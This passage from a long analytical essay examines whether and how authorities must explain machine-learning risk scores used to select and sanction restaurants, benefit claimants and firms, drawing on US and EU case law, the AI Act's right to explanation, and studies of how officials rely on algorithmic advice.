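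In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) replies that the Contraband Detector is unrealistically mysterious. People can change a real system's inputs and observe the effect on its output, and they can ask its engineers where the training data came from. Selbst argues that an explanation is useful only as the answer to a specific question, such as whether a model treats a protected group differently. When police receive an anonymous tip, judges want to know whether it is reliable, not how the informant's mind works.

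Selbst also thinks that a good model already accounts for innocent explanations. If it has data on home servers, a house with a server will get a lower probability. People are still necessary because a model can't account for facts outside its data. A man who flies to Miami for two days and pays in cash may look like a drug courier, but less so if the Super Bowl is there that weekend.

Brennan-Marquez and Selbst would therefore both want an official who can take into account that a restaurant's owner filed late from a hospital bed. They disagree about whether there must also be a story connecting late filing with warm fridges. Such stories are weak evidence alone. Lombardy's inspectors had a plausible one about safety supervisors with too many sites, but the records suggested the opposite. An official who offers a story should also have to show that someone has tested it.

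### Clear rules that make no sense

People may be able to follow a model's rules without seeing why those rules should predict the outcome. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call such a model nonintuitive. They distinguish it from an inscrutable model, such as one with 500 trees, whose rules people cannot follow.

The alimony feature in the French benefit model illustrates the second problem. Anyone can read the rule, but it seems absurd that declaring no alimony should count against a household as much as declaring some. A simpler model would not have made the rule less strange.

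Selbst and Barocas observe that people usually rely on intuition to judge whether what a model does is acceptable. Intuition works badly for machine learning because people often value these models for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. They recommend asking how the developers built the model as well as how it works. In Chicago, for instance, someone who asked what the label recorded would have had reason to suspect that the model was partly measuring how strict inspectors were.

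If the inspectorate dropped every feature its officials could not explain, it might lose some of the most useful associations in the model. It could instead investigate such a feature before using it, for example by checking whether the feature still predicts breaches when inspectors visit restaurants chosen at random.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London uses examples like this to argue that proven accuracy can justify relying on an opaque system. Knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, so he thinks testing whether something works can be more important than explaining how. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), Babic and Cohen warn that, in medicine and elsewhere, insisting on a readable model may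 mean accepting a less accurate one.

London's argument applies fairly well to selection. The inspectorate can test whether its model finds more breaches than the alternatives, and a lottery like OSHA's can show whether visits prevent harm. If both turn out to be true, rejecting the model because nobody can explain it would mean that more diners fall ill.

The comparison with medicine is much weaker as a defence of fines than of inspections. Trials of aspirin show that the drug causes relief, even if they do not show how, whereas a risk score is based only on association. Diagnosis is a closer comparison, since a doctor may rely on a scan that a program marked as suspicious without knowing why the program marked it. But doctors often take a tissue sample before they operate, and the inspectorate can likewise send someone with a thermometer before it imposes a fine.

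Medical researchers can also follow every patient in a study, including those the program did not flag, while a supervisor's records mostly cover the cases that someone chose to check. Patients can normally refuse treatment, which is meant to benefit them, whereas a restaurant owner cannot refuse a fine, which is meant to protect other people. Finally, owners respond to how the inspectorate decides whom to fine, while a tumour does not change in response to how doctors diagnose it.

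### What a score can support

People often ask for an explanation because they want to judge whether a decision is justified, as Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. But an accurate explanation may not settle whether it is. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to the rejection. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not show that the lender should have considered the applicant's age.

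To justify a visit, the inspectorate has to show that it is allowed to inspect restaurants, that it cannot inspect them all, that restaurants like this one are in breach more often than others, and that it is fair to select restaurants by the features they share. Statistics directly support the claim about breaches. The inspectorate is not accusing the owner of anything, so the visit can be justified even if the restaurant turns out to be compliant.

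To justify a fine, the inspectorate has to show that this restaurant broke a particular rule, for example by keeping raw chicken at 11°C on 3 March. A score of 0.90 does not even identify the rule, and a perfect explanation of the score would only show how the model combined the features.

Visiting the 200 restaurants would also be more accurate than fining them all, because it should clear most of the 20 compliant owners. It would take a fifth of the inspectorate's annual visits, but even someone who cares only about accuracy should want it unless the inspectors could prevent more harm elsewhere.

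It is harder to say whether a score should count alongside other evidence. Suppose inspectors use a quick hygiene test that gives the right result 80% of the time, and two restaurants fail it. One had a score of 0.90 and the other 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a breach at the first is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%

The same calculation gives only 31% for the second restaurant. If the inspectorate fined only the first, its arithmetic would be sound, but it would be treating two restaurants that failed the same test differently because of matters such as late paperwork. With a test that is right 99% of the time, the probabilities would be 99.9% and 92%, so the score would matter much less. It is usually better to use the score to decide where to gather more evidence, and then base the finding on that evidence.

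There may be no such test for a bank that mishandled a payment last year, or for a tax return that officials check only against databases. A supervisor could ask for records because of a high score. It should be more careful about treating missing records as proof, because a compliant firm may be unable to produce them, just as John had no ticket to show.

### When selection is itself a burden

A visit is less serious than a fine, but it still burdens the person. A restaurant owner loses part of a working day, and the French claimants describe home visits that are much more intrusive. If inspectors visit restaurants that score 0.40, most of the owners they visit will have done nothing wrong.

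Brennan-Marquez mentions the legal scholar Jane Bambauer's proposal that courts judge searches by their "hassle" rate, which reflects how many innocent people they affect. A more accurate model reduces that number, since only 20 of the 200 restaurants that score 0.90 would receive an unnecessary visit. But it may repeatedly send inspectors to the same compliant people, because the owner of a small restaurant cannot easily make it larger. In France, for example, single parents received about half of the checks prompted by the 2018 scores, though most of them had no large overpayment.

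One response is to choose people at random. Brennan-Marquez cites Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares, who would abandon individual suspicion and use the randomised checkpoint as their model. Everyone would then face the same chance of a check. However, random checks could find far fewer breaches. If 18% of all restaurants are in breach, 1,000 random visits would find about 180 breaches, compared with 400 from the same number of visits to restaurants that score 0.40. An inspectorate could instead limit how often it visits a restaurant that keeps passing, and use random visits for part of its programme.

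Thomson's point about the harm mistakes do applies here too. A score of 0.40 may be enough to justify an hour's inspection of a commercial kitchen, where owners expect inspections. It is a much weaker reason to enter someone's home. If a benefit authority stops a family's payments while it investigates, the family may be unable to pay the rent, whatever the investigators find, so the authority should have evidence about that particular family before it stops the payments.

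## What reasons the law requires at each stage

The noodle bar's owner could ask why the inspector came and why the inspectorate then imposed a fine. In most legal systems, an authority must give full reasons for the fine but few or none for the visit.

### Why a visit often needs no stated reasons

Under an EU regulation on official controls, food inspectorates must inspect regularly and according to risk. They must consider, among other things, a firm's past record and the reliability of its own checks. An inspector can cite this general duty to justify a visit, without explaining why a noodle bar was inspected before the café next door.

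American agencies have a similar freedom, because they can't pursue every breach. Bell (2021) explains in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that American law has long treated enforcement as inherently discretionary. It generally does not count the cost of being investigated as a harm, on the reasoning that nothing bad will follow if the firm has complied.

An inspectorate may also want to keep its selection criteria secret. If owners knew that it never visits a restaurant scoring below 0.35, some would aim for 0.34, and the cutoff would in effect replace the hygiene rules. Bell describes how American courts deciding what agencies must disclose try to prevent "secret law" without helping people evade the law. He adds that publishing a complex model could favour wealthy and sophisticated firms, which are best placed to exploit it.

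When German tax offices select returns for closer review, the law gives taxpayers safeguards instead of reasons. The Fiscal Code lets the offices use automated risk management to make the selection, and forbids them to publish details that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. As safeguards, they must also select enough returns at random, have officials examine the returns that the system flags, let officials pick others themselves, and regularly check that the system meets its aims.

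An authority still may not choose people by race or religion, but it can be hard to prove that it did. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants said that prosecutors had singled them out because they were black. The Supreme Court held that they could not see the prosecution's files until they produced some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races. Someone selected by a secret model would face much the same difficulty, because the agency holds the evidence.

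### Inspections that need grounds

In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to enter the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled in his favor.

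The Court required less for an inspection warrant than police need for a criminal search. A judge can issue the warrant if the agency has specific evidence of a breach at the firm or chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court's examples were how employees are spread across industries in an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of it. The aim was to stop inspectors in the field from deciding on their own whom to search.

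A score of 0.40 would be weak specific evidence, because it mostly describes other restaurants. It fits the second route better, because the inspectorate applies the same formula to all 10,000 restaurants and no inspector picks out the noodle bar. But a judge might ask whether the criteria are really neutral, and the strongest feature in Chicago's model described inspectors. An agency with an opaque model could not answer by handing over the formula. It would have to explain how it chose the features and labels, and use test results to show whom the model selects. OSHA's lottery among workplaces with high injury rates would be much easier to defend.

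Most owners let inspectors in, so agencies seldom need a warrant. They don't need one at all in a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor, firearms and mining. But the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, that even in these industries the law authorising the inspections must limit inspectors' discretion. In 2015 the Court declined to count hotels among them.

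EU competition law is stricter about selection. The European Commission may search a company's offices without warning, but its decision must state the subject and purpose of the search, and the Commission must already hold sufficiently serious evidence of an infringement. It need not reveal that evidence when its inspectors arrive, but the EU courts can examine the evidence if the company later challenges the search.

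The EU courts do annul such decisions. In 2012 the General Court found that the Commission had ordered a search of the manufacturer Nexans covering all electric cables, although it had reasonable grounds only for high-voltage underwater and underground ones. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled searches of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicions.

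By the same reasoning, a program that flagged unusual prices would have to support suspicion about particular products. The Commission would also have to keep the data and the version of the program it used, or no court could check what the Commission knew when it decided.

The European Union wrote a similar test into law in July 2026, when it gave its AI Office new powers to inspect AI companies. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge must check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Office to explain in detail why it suspects a breach, but may not demand its case file or review whether the inspection is necessary.

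### Courts on programs that select people

The closest European ruling on machine learning at the selection stage concerns an EU directive on airline passenger data. Under the directive, police units compare passengers' data with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to choose whom to examine more closely for links to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the directive. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld it but interpreted it narrowly.

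The Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weights, without human review. It reasoned that criteria a program can rewrite are not pre-determined. It also reasoned that, because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, who could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

The Court also required officials to review every match individually. It had good reason to, since figures before it showed that in 2018 and 2019 human review found at least five of every six people flagged by the automated search to be false matches. Officials need not tell passengers the criteria while still reviewing their cases. But if a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it.

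It is unclear how far this ruling extends. The first reason depends on the wording of one directive. A food inspectorate could also argue that its model is not self-learning in the Court's sense, because its data scientists train it once a year and do not change it in between. That would address the concern about criteria that change by themselves, but not the concern about remedies, because a model with 500 trees is just as hard to follow when nobody alters it.

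A Dutch court had reached a similar conclusion about benefits two years earlier. The government's SyRI system combined records from several authorities and flagged people who might be committing fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly so that people could not adapt to them. The District Court of The Hague accepted in 2020 that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and it held that the legislation violated the right to private life. The two rulings suggest that a European authority may withhold its criteria from the people it checks but must disclose them to the court.

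### Reasons for a finding or a sanction in EU law

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration by the EU's own institutions, which includes their duty to give reasons for their decisions. When national authorities apply EU law, its general principles impose a similar duty on them, and national law often does too. The regulation on official controls also requires a food inspectorate to notify the owner in writing of any measure it takes and the reasons for it.

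Under the EU courts' test, the statement of reasons must show the authority's reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to decide whether to challenge the decision and for a court to review it. Whether the reasons are correct is a separate question. In a 2019 case, Austrian police had closed a massage studio on suspicion of unlicensed prostitution. The law they acted under did not require them to give written reasons, but it required the owner to give reasons for her appeal. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this combination.

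If the inspectorate used the score only to choose the noodle bar for inspection, it can leave the score out of the letter about the fine. The letter needs only the fridge temperature, the raw chicken, the rule and the grounds for the amount. But if an official imposed a fine instead of a warning because the bar had scored 0.90, the score was part of the reasoning, and leaving it out would conceal something the owner could challenge. If the inspectorate included the score, it would have to explain why a number about the likelihood of a breach should make the penalty for a proven breach heavier, and it is hard to think of a good reason.

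When an authority uses a model as evidence, the other side must be able to contest it. In 2013 the European Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model that predicted the merger's effect on prices. The Commission had changed the model after last discussing it with UPS and never sent UPS the final version. The EU courts annulled the decision, with the Court of Justice upholding the annulment in 2019. UPS's experts could have understood the final version because the model was ordinary econometrics. Disclosure would be a weaker safeguard for a model that no expert can read.

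### Grounds and rational connections in US law

American courts judge an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation, and said that earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also argued that the Commission's experience of the industry justified the order, but the Court refused to consider a ground missing from the original decision. The Commission issued a new order based on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

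*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added a test of the quality of an agency's reasons. The road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, on the grounds that people could detach the belts. The Court set the decision aside because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

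Suppose an American agency fined a restaurant based on its score. Under *Chenery*, the agency could not defend the fine in court by citing a warm fridge that its decision had not mentioned. It would also have difficulty relying on a post-hoc explanation of the score that its experts computed for the trial. The agency would call the explanation evidence of its original grounds, but the owner could reply that it was a new account and that a different comparison group would have produced another one.

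A decision to inspect would satisfy *State Farm* more easily than a decision to fine. If tests show that restaurants scoring 0.40 are in breach twice as often as average, the score is rationally connected to the visit, whatever the cause. Its connection to a fine is much weaker, because the score does not identify which rule the restaurant broke.

The Houston school district used a private company's secret algorithm to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and it considered the scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The teachers could not recalculate their scores or look for errors. They claimed that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the claim to go to trial. The district then settled, so no appeal court ruled on it.

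### What courts require of automated decisions

In June 2018 France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, approved a law that let authorities make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. It did so because of the law's safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main characteristics if the person affected asks. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. The person can appeal, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely only on the algorithm.

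The Conseil then added its own condition that the authority must understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision. The ruling does not stop officials from using such a system as one source among several. In a 2019 decision on tax officials who collect data from online platforms, the Conseil noted that they could not start proceedings on automated results alone and had to assess each person's situation first.

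French law also lists what a person can request after an algorithm has contributed to a decision, including the data, parameters and weights used in their case. It exempts information that could hamper the detection of offences. This exemption matters most at the selection stage, where supervisors use scoring most.

EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to leave out any score that a person looks at. The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. The Court reasoned that this would leave her without protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws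 strongly" on it. The claimants in the French benefits litigation rely on this ruling.

Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Usually only the last of these is realistic for a supervisor. The preamble to the data protection regulation gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might cover.

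In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court held that the company that made the assessment must, on request, describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. As datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment, the explanation must also be concise and easily accessible, and merely communicating an algorithm is not enough.

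The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The inspectorate could produce such a counterfactual explanation even for a model with 500 trees, for example "with one complaint instead of two, your score would have been 0.26". An explanation from LIME fits the ruling less well, because it describes a simpler substitute rather than the procedure the company actually applied. Neither explanation would show why late filers have warm fridges, but the Court asks for an account of the calculation, which a company can give without knowing any causes outside the model.

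A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

### Who falls outside these rights

The data protection regulation protects people, not companies. If the noodle bar's owner trades under her own name, data about the business may also be data about her. If she runs it through a limited company, the company has no rights under the regulation, even though the kitchen and the score are the same.

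The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if an authority or company based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

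The article applies only to high-risk systems in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, and excludes one of those areas, critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes several police uses, but not food hygiene or workplace safety inspections.

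Under the Act's preamble, systems intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, and neither do those of the financial intelligence units that analyse reports of suspected money laundering. A tax office that investigates crimes may still fall under the law enforcement category. Financial supervisors are also mostly outside the high-risk list, which covers lenders that score people for credit but not supervisors that score lenders.

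The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a category referring to "natural persons" does not cover a system intended to assess only companies. They are less clear about small traders. Sole traders count as natural persons, but one example excludes a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data.

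The draft is firmer than data protection law on human involvement. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and its provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a person to the process. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, so a benefit authority that scores families to choose whom to check could not rely on it. The authority could still argue that choosing someone for a check is not yet an evaluation of their eligibility, and that the system is therefore not on the high-risk list.

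| Use of a score | Explanation under data protection law | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit authority cuts a family's payments | If the decision counts as automated | Yes |
| A tax office selects a person for an ordinary audit | If the selection counts as an automated decision | No |
| A customs office selects a company's container | No | No |
| A financial supervisor decides which bank to examine | No | No |
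| A food inspectorate selects a sole trader's restaurant | If the selection counts as an automated decision | No |
| A food inspectorate selects a company's restaurant | No | No |

Under ordinary administrative law, a bank can demand reasons for a fine, but neither of these two laws entitles it to learn why its score led to an examination.

### When Article 86 applies

In April 2025 Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that the right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium (2025)). Six days before that date, an amendment to the AI Act came into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027.

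The amendment did not change when Article 86 starts to apply. It postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address.

Even so, the right may have little effect for some time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification of high-risk systems among the postponed rules, and the amendment does not settle whether this also delays the right. A benefit authority could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 covers none of them before then. A claimant could answer that the list already exists and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay the right.

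High-risk systems already in use before the new date may have even longer to comply. The Act generally applies to them only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that introduces a model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore claim that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until that deadline.

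### Whether existing law can cope

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the American law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing US law can accommodate machine learning. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see what an agency is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, in which the agency explains why. They argue that an agency can give adequate reasons without tracing how a model reached each output. It can state the goal it gave the model, justify its choice of data, and show by testing that the model achieves the goal better than the alternatives.

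They expect courts to accept this, because American judges defer most to agencies on technical predictions. In due process cases, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards. A model that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well under that test. Coglianese and Lehr see less room for machine learning in writing regulations. According to Bell, they think that writing regulations involves value judgments and requires the agency to interpret the relationship between a possible rule and its effects as causal.

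Bell is more doubtful, and his best example is *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998). Under the labour board's stated standard, a company could refuse to bargain with a union if it had a "reasonable doubt" that most workers still supported the union. In practice, the board demanded proof that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell thinks a model trained on past inspections does this too. The hygiene rules are about temperature and storage, but the model applies an unannounced standard based on filing dates and complaints.

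He also separates predictions from facts about the past. A model may be good at predicting whether a pilot will be safe. Whether a manager dismissed a worker for joining a union depends on what happened in one workplace, and witnesses and documents are better evidence of that than correlations from other cases.

An agency that publishes a model's pattern as a formal rule could still lose in court. Bell imagines an agency refusing licences to drivers because an algorithm links lorry accidents to credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. He expects courts to strike the rule down as arbitrary unless the agency can show an intuitive or causal link to dangerous driving. Some other factor might explain the pattern, and many safe drivers would lose their livelihoods. Drivers would also have a reason to improve their credit scores instead of their driving. Anyone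 objecting to the draft rule would have to find the real cause themselves or prove that there was none.

Some scholars want courts to review how an agency built and tested its model rather than review each output. Bell sees the appeal but asks how judges without technical training would do it. Courts faced a similar problem when Congress created agencies to deal with complex scientific subjects. They responded by checking whether the agency had considered the relevant factors, ignored irrelevant ones and let the public take part.

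Coglianese and Lehr seem to have the stronger argument about visits. The law rarely sets a standard for choosing whom to inspect, so a model usually has no announced standard to displace, and test results are a sensible reason for preferring one list of places to inspect to another. Bell has the stronger argument about breaches and fines, because the law does set a standard for those, and evidence that a model is right about most restaurants does not show that a particular restaurant failed to meet it.

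Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), make a moral objection that would remain even if the courts sided with Coglianese and Lehr. They argue that giving people reasons respects them as agents, so an authority that uses an inscrutable prediction always sacrifices some of that respect, though greater accuracy may justify it. They also worry about a long-run reversal of what the sociologist Max Weber called "disenchantment", the process in modern history, including the rise of rational bureaucracy, by which the world becomes less mysterious. If officials increasingly acted on predictions that nobody could explain, people would come to understand less of how the state treats them.

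Sarid and Ben-Zvi make an exception for predictions that someone can verify independently on receiving them, such as a match between a face and a photograph. They do not extend it to predictions about which factories need an inspector. But an inspector who visits the factory will soon find out whether the prediction was right, and any penalty can then rest on what the inspector saw. Their objection is stronger where no inspection follows, as when an authority refuses bail or a visa because of a score. It also applies to an owner who passes every inspection and never learns why the inspectors keep coming. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice had the narrower, more legal concern that a person cannot effectively challenge what neither they nor the judge can understand.

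### Checking a letter against the statute

A decision letter may be easy to read and still give a reason that the law does not recognise. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026, first released in late 2025) proposes checking such letters by computer and tests this on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops payments, it must send a notice stating the legal basis for its decision.

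OpenAI's o1, a language model, translates the state's eligibility rules into formal logic, and each rule keeps a reference to the provision it came from. The model then translates the county's explanation in the same way. The program adds the facts of the case, and a solver, which is ordinary software for testing logical statements, checks whether the rules, explanation and facts can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a small set of rules that conflict with the explanation.

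In one case, a county had stopped a person's payments because their income was too high. The person lived alone in San Diego and had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rule. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction with the income rule.

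They did the same with 50 cases from a public register of appeals, testing each with its real decision and again with the opposite one. The program classified 97.7% correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the provision concerned, scoring 0.83 for citizenship rules but only 0.51 for income rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This was an easy test, because few authorities would send a letter as absurd as "your income is too high, so you qualify." Authorities are more likely to apply last year's limit, overlook an exception or omit a condition, and the experiment did not measure how often the program would catch such mistakes. Using one language model for both translations is also risky, because it could mistranslate the statute and the letter in the same way, making them appear to agree.

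The method has a clear advantage for supervisors because it needs no access to the scoring model and works equally well whether a formula, a neural network or an official made the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla regard it as a complement to model audits, and stress that a contradiction shows a fault in the justification, but not necessarily in the decision.

A letter can also pass the check even if the reason it gives had nothing to do with the decision. For example, the letter that left out the inspector's remark that the noodle bar's owner "needs a lesson" would pass.

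## What officials do with scores and explanations

Few people take a supervisor to court, so the official who handles a file is often the only person in a position to notice that a score or a draft letter is wrong. Most supervisors keep an official between the model's output and the decision, partly because the law restricts decisions by machine alone. An official can also consider facts outside the model's data, such as a hospital stay that made an owner file late, and a court or committee needs someone to question.

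People call this arrangement a "human in the loop". It protects the owner only if the official disagrees with the model in the right cases.

### What independent judgment takes

If one planner at the food inspectorate has to approve the year's list of 1,000 restaurants in a 40-hour week, each restaurant gets 2.4 minutes, which is enough to read the name and the score but hardly to study the file. Even a planner with more time can add little if the file holds only the features the model has already used. To improve on the score, the planner needs a fact the model lacked, such as the hospital stay, or a reason to doubt a feature, such as a complaint that was really about the restaurant next door.

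The planner also needs the authority to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations tell overseers clearly that they may override a system, train them on examples of its errors, and show them its confidence and limits when they decide. Where managers count closed cases, overriding the system should not harm an official's career.

Fear of blame can discourage officials from overriding a score even where the rules allow it. If a planner takes a restaurant that scored 0.90 off the inspection list and its customers fall ill, people will ask why, but probably nobody will object if the planner leaves it on and the kitchen turns out to be spotless. The planner will also seldom learn which removals were mistakes, because inspectors do not visit the restaurants removed from the list.

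### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. An inspector with this bias might act on a high score despite signs that it is wrong, or ignore a chef's warning about a restaurant because the restaurant scored only 0.05. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a computer's advice even when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than their own judgment.

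Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 on how people respond to algorithmic predictions. Participants had to make a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

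The second and third experiments also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background to test for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 605 Dutch citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 Dutch citizens | No | Yes |
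| 1,345 Dutch civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

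The first column of results is also less reassuring than it looks. Participants did not trust algorithms more than experts, but they might have trusted both too much.

Police officers seem to rely on their own judgment first. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed 124 Dutch officers three imaginary crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where officers should go to close off the area. Officers trusted and followed the recommendation more when it matched their professional intuition. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Such officers may reject bad recommendations that go against their instincts, but they are also unlikely to use good ones to correct their own mistakes.

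Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online crowd workers, who often try to finish tasks quickly, answered questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. In all four that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own work. A few studies did find the bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

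### Caseworkers in Colorado

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. As part of a randomised trial, the county let some teams see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports, including some for which the team had no score.

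The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model gave too much weight to old records or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score. Yet the caseworkers did not object to the tool in principle.

Their caution was partly reasonable, because even among children with the highest score, only 35% were likely to be removed from home. But if officials hardly ever change a decision because of a score, the model can do little good or harm, however accurate or biased it is. This may be why the wider trial found only modest effects.

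Other officials also seem to defer less than critics fear. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment, some avoided the tool, and few simply deferred to it. Interviewees may be reluctant to admit that they follow a computer. Habits can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

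The conditions in Douglas County favoured independent judgment. The tool was new, and caseworkers discussed each report as a group, on camera. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase reliance on a computer, while having to answer to other people reduced it. A benefit official who works alone through a long queue may behave differently.

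### Whether explanations help officials catch mistakes

An explanation can make advice more convincing without making it easier to judge. Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she follows 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she follows 80% of each.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
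|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| With explanations | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

With the explanations, she makes six more correct decisions, but she also accepts two more wrong recommendations and is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were right only half the time, the explanations would not improve her results.

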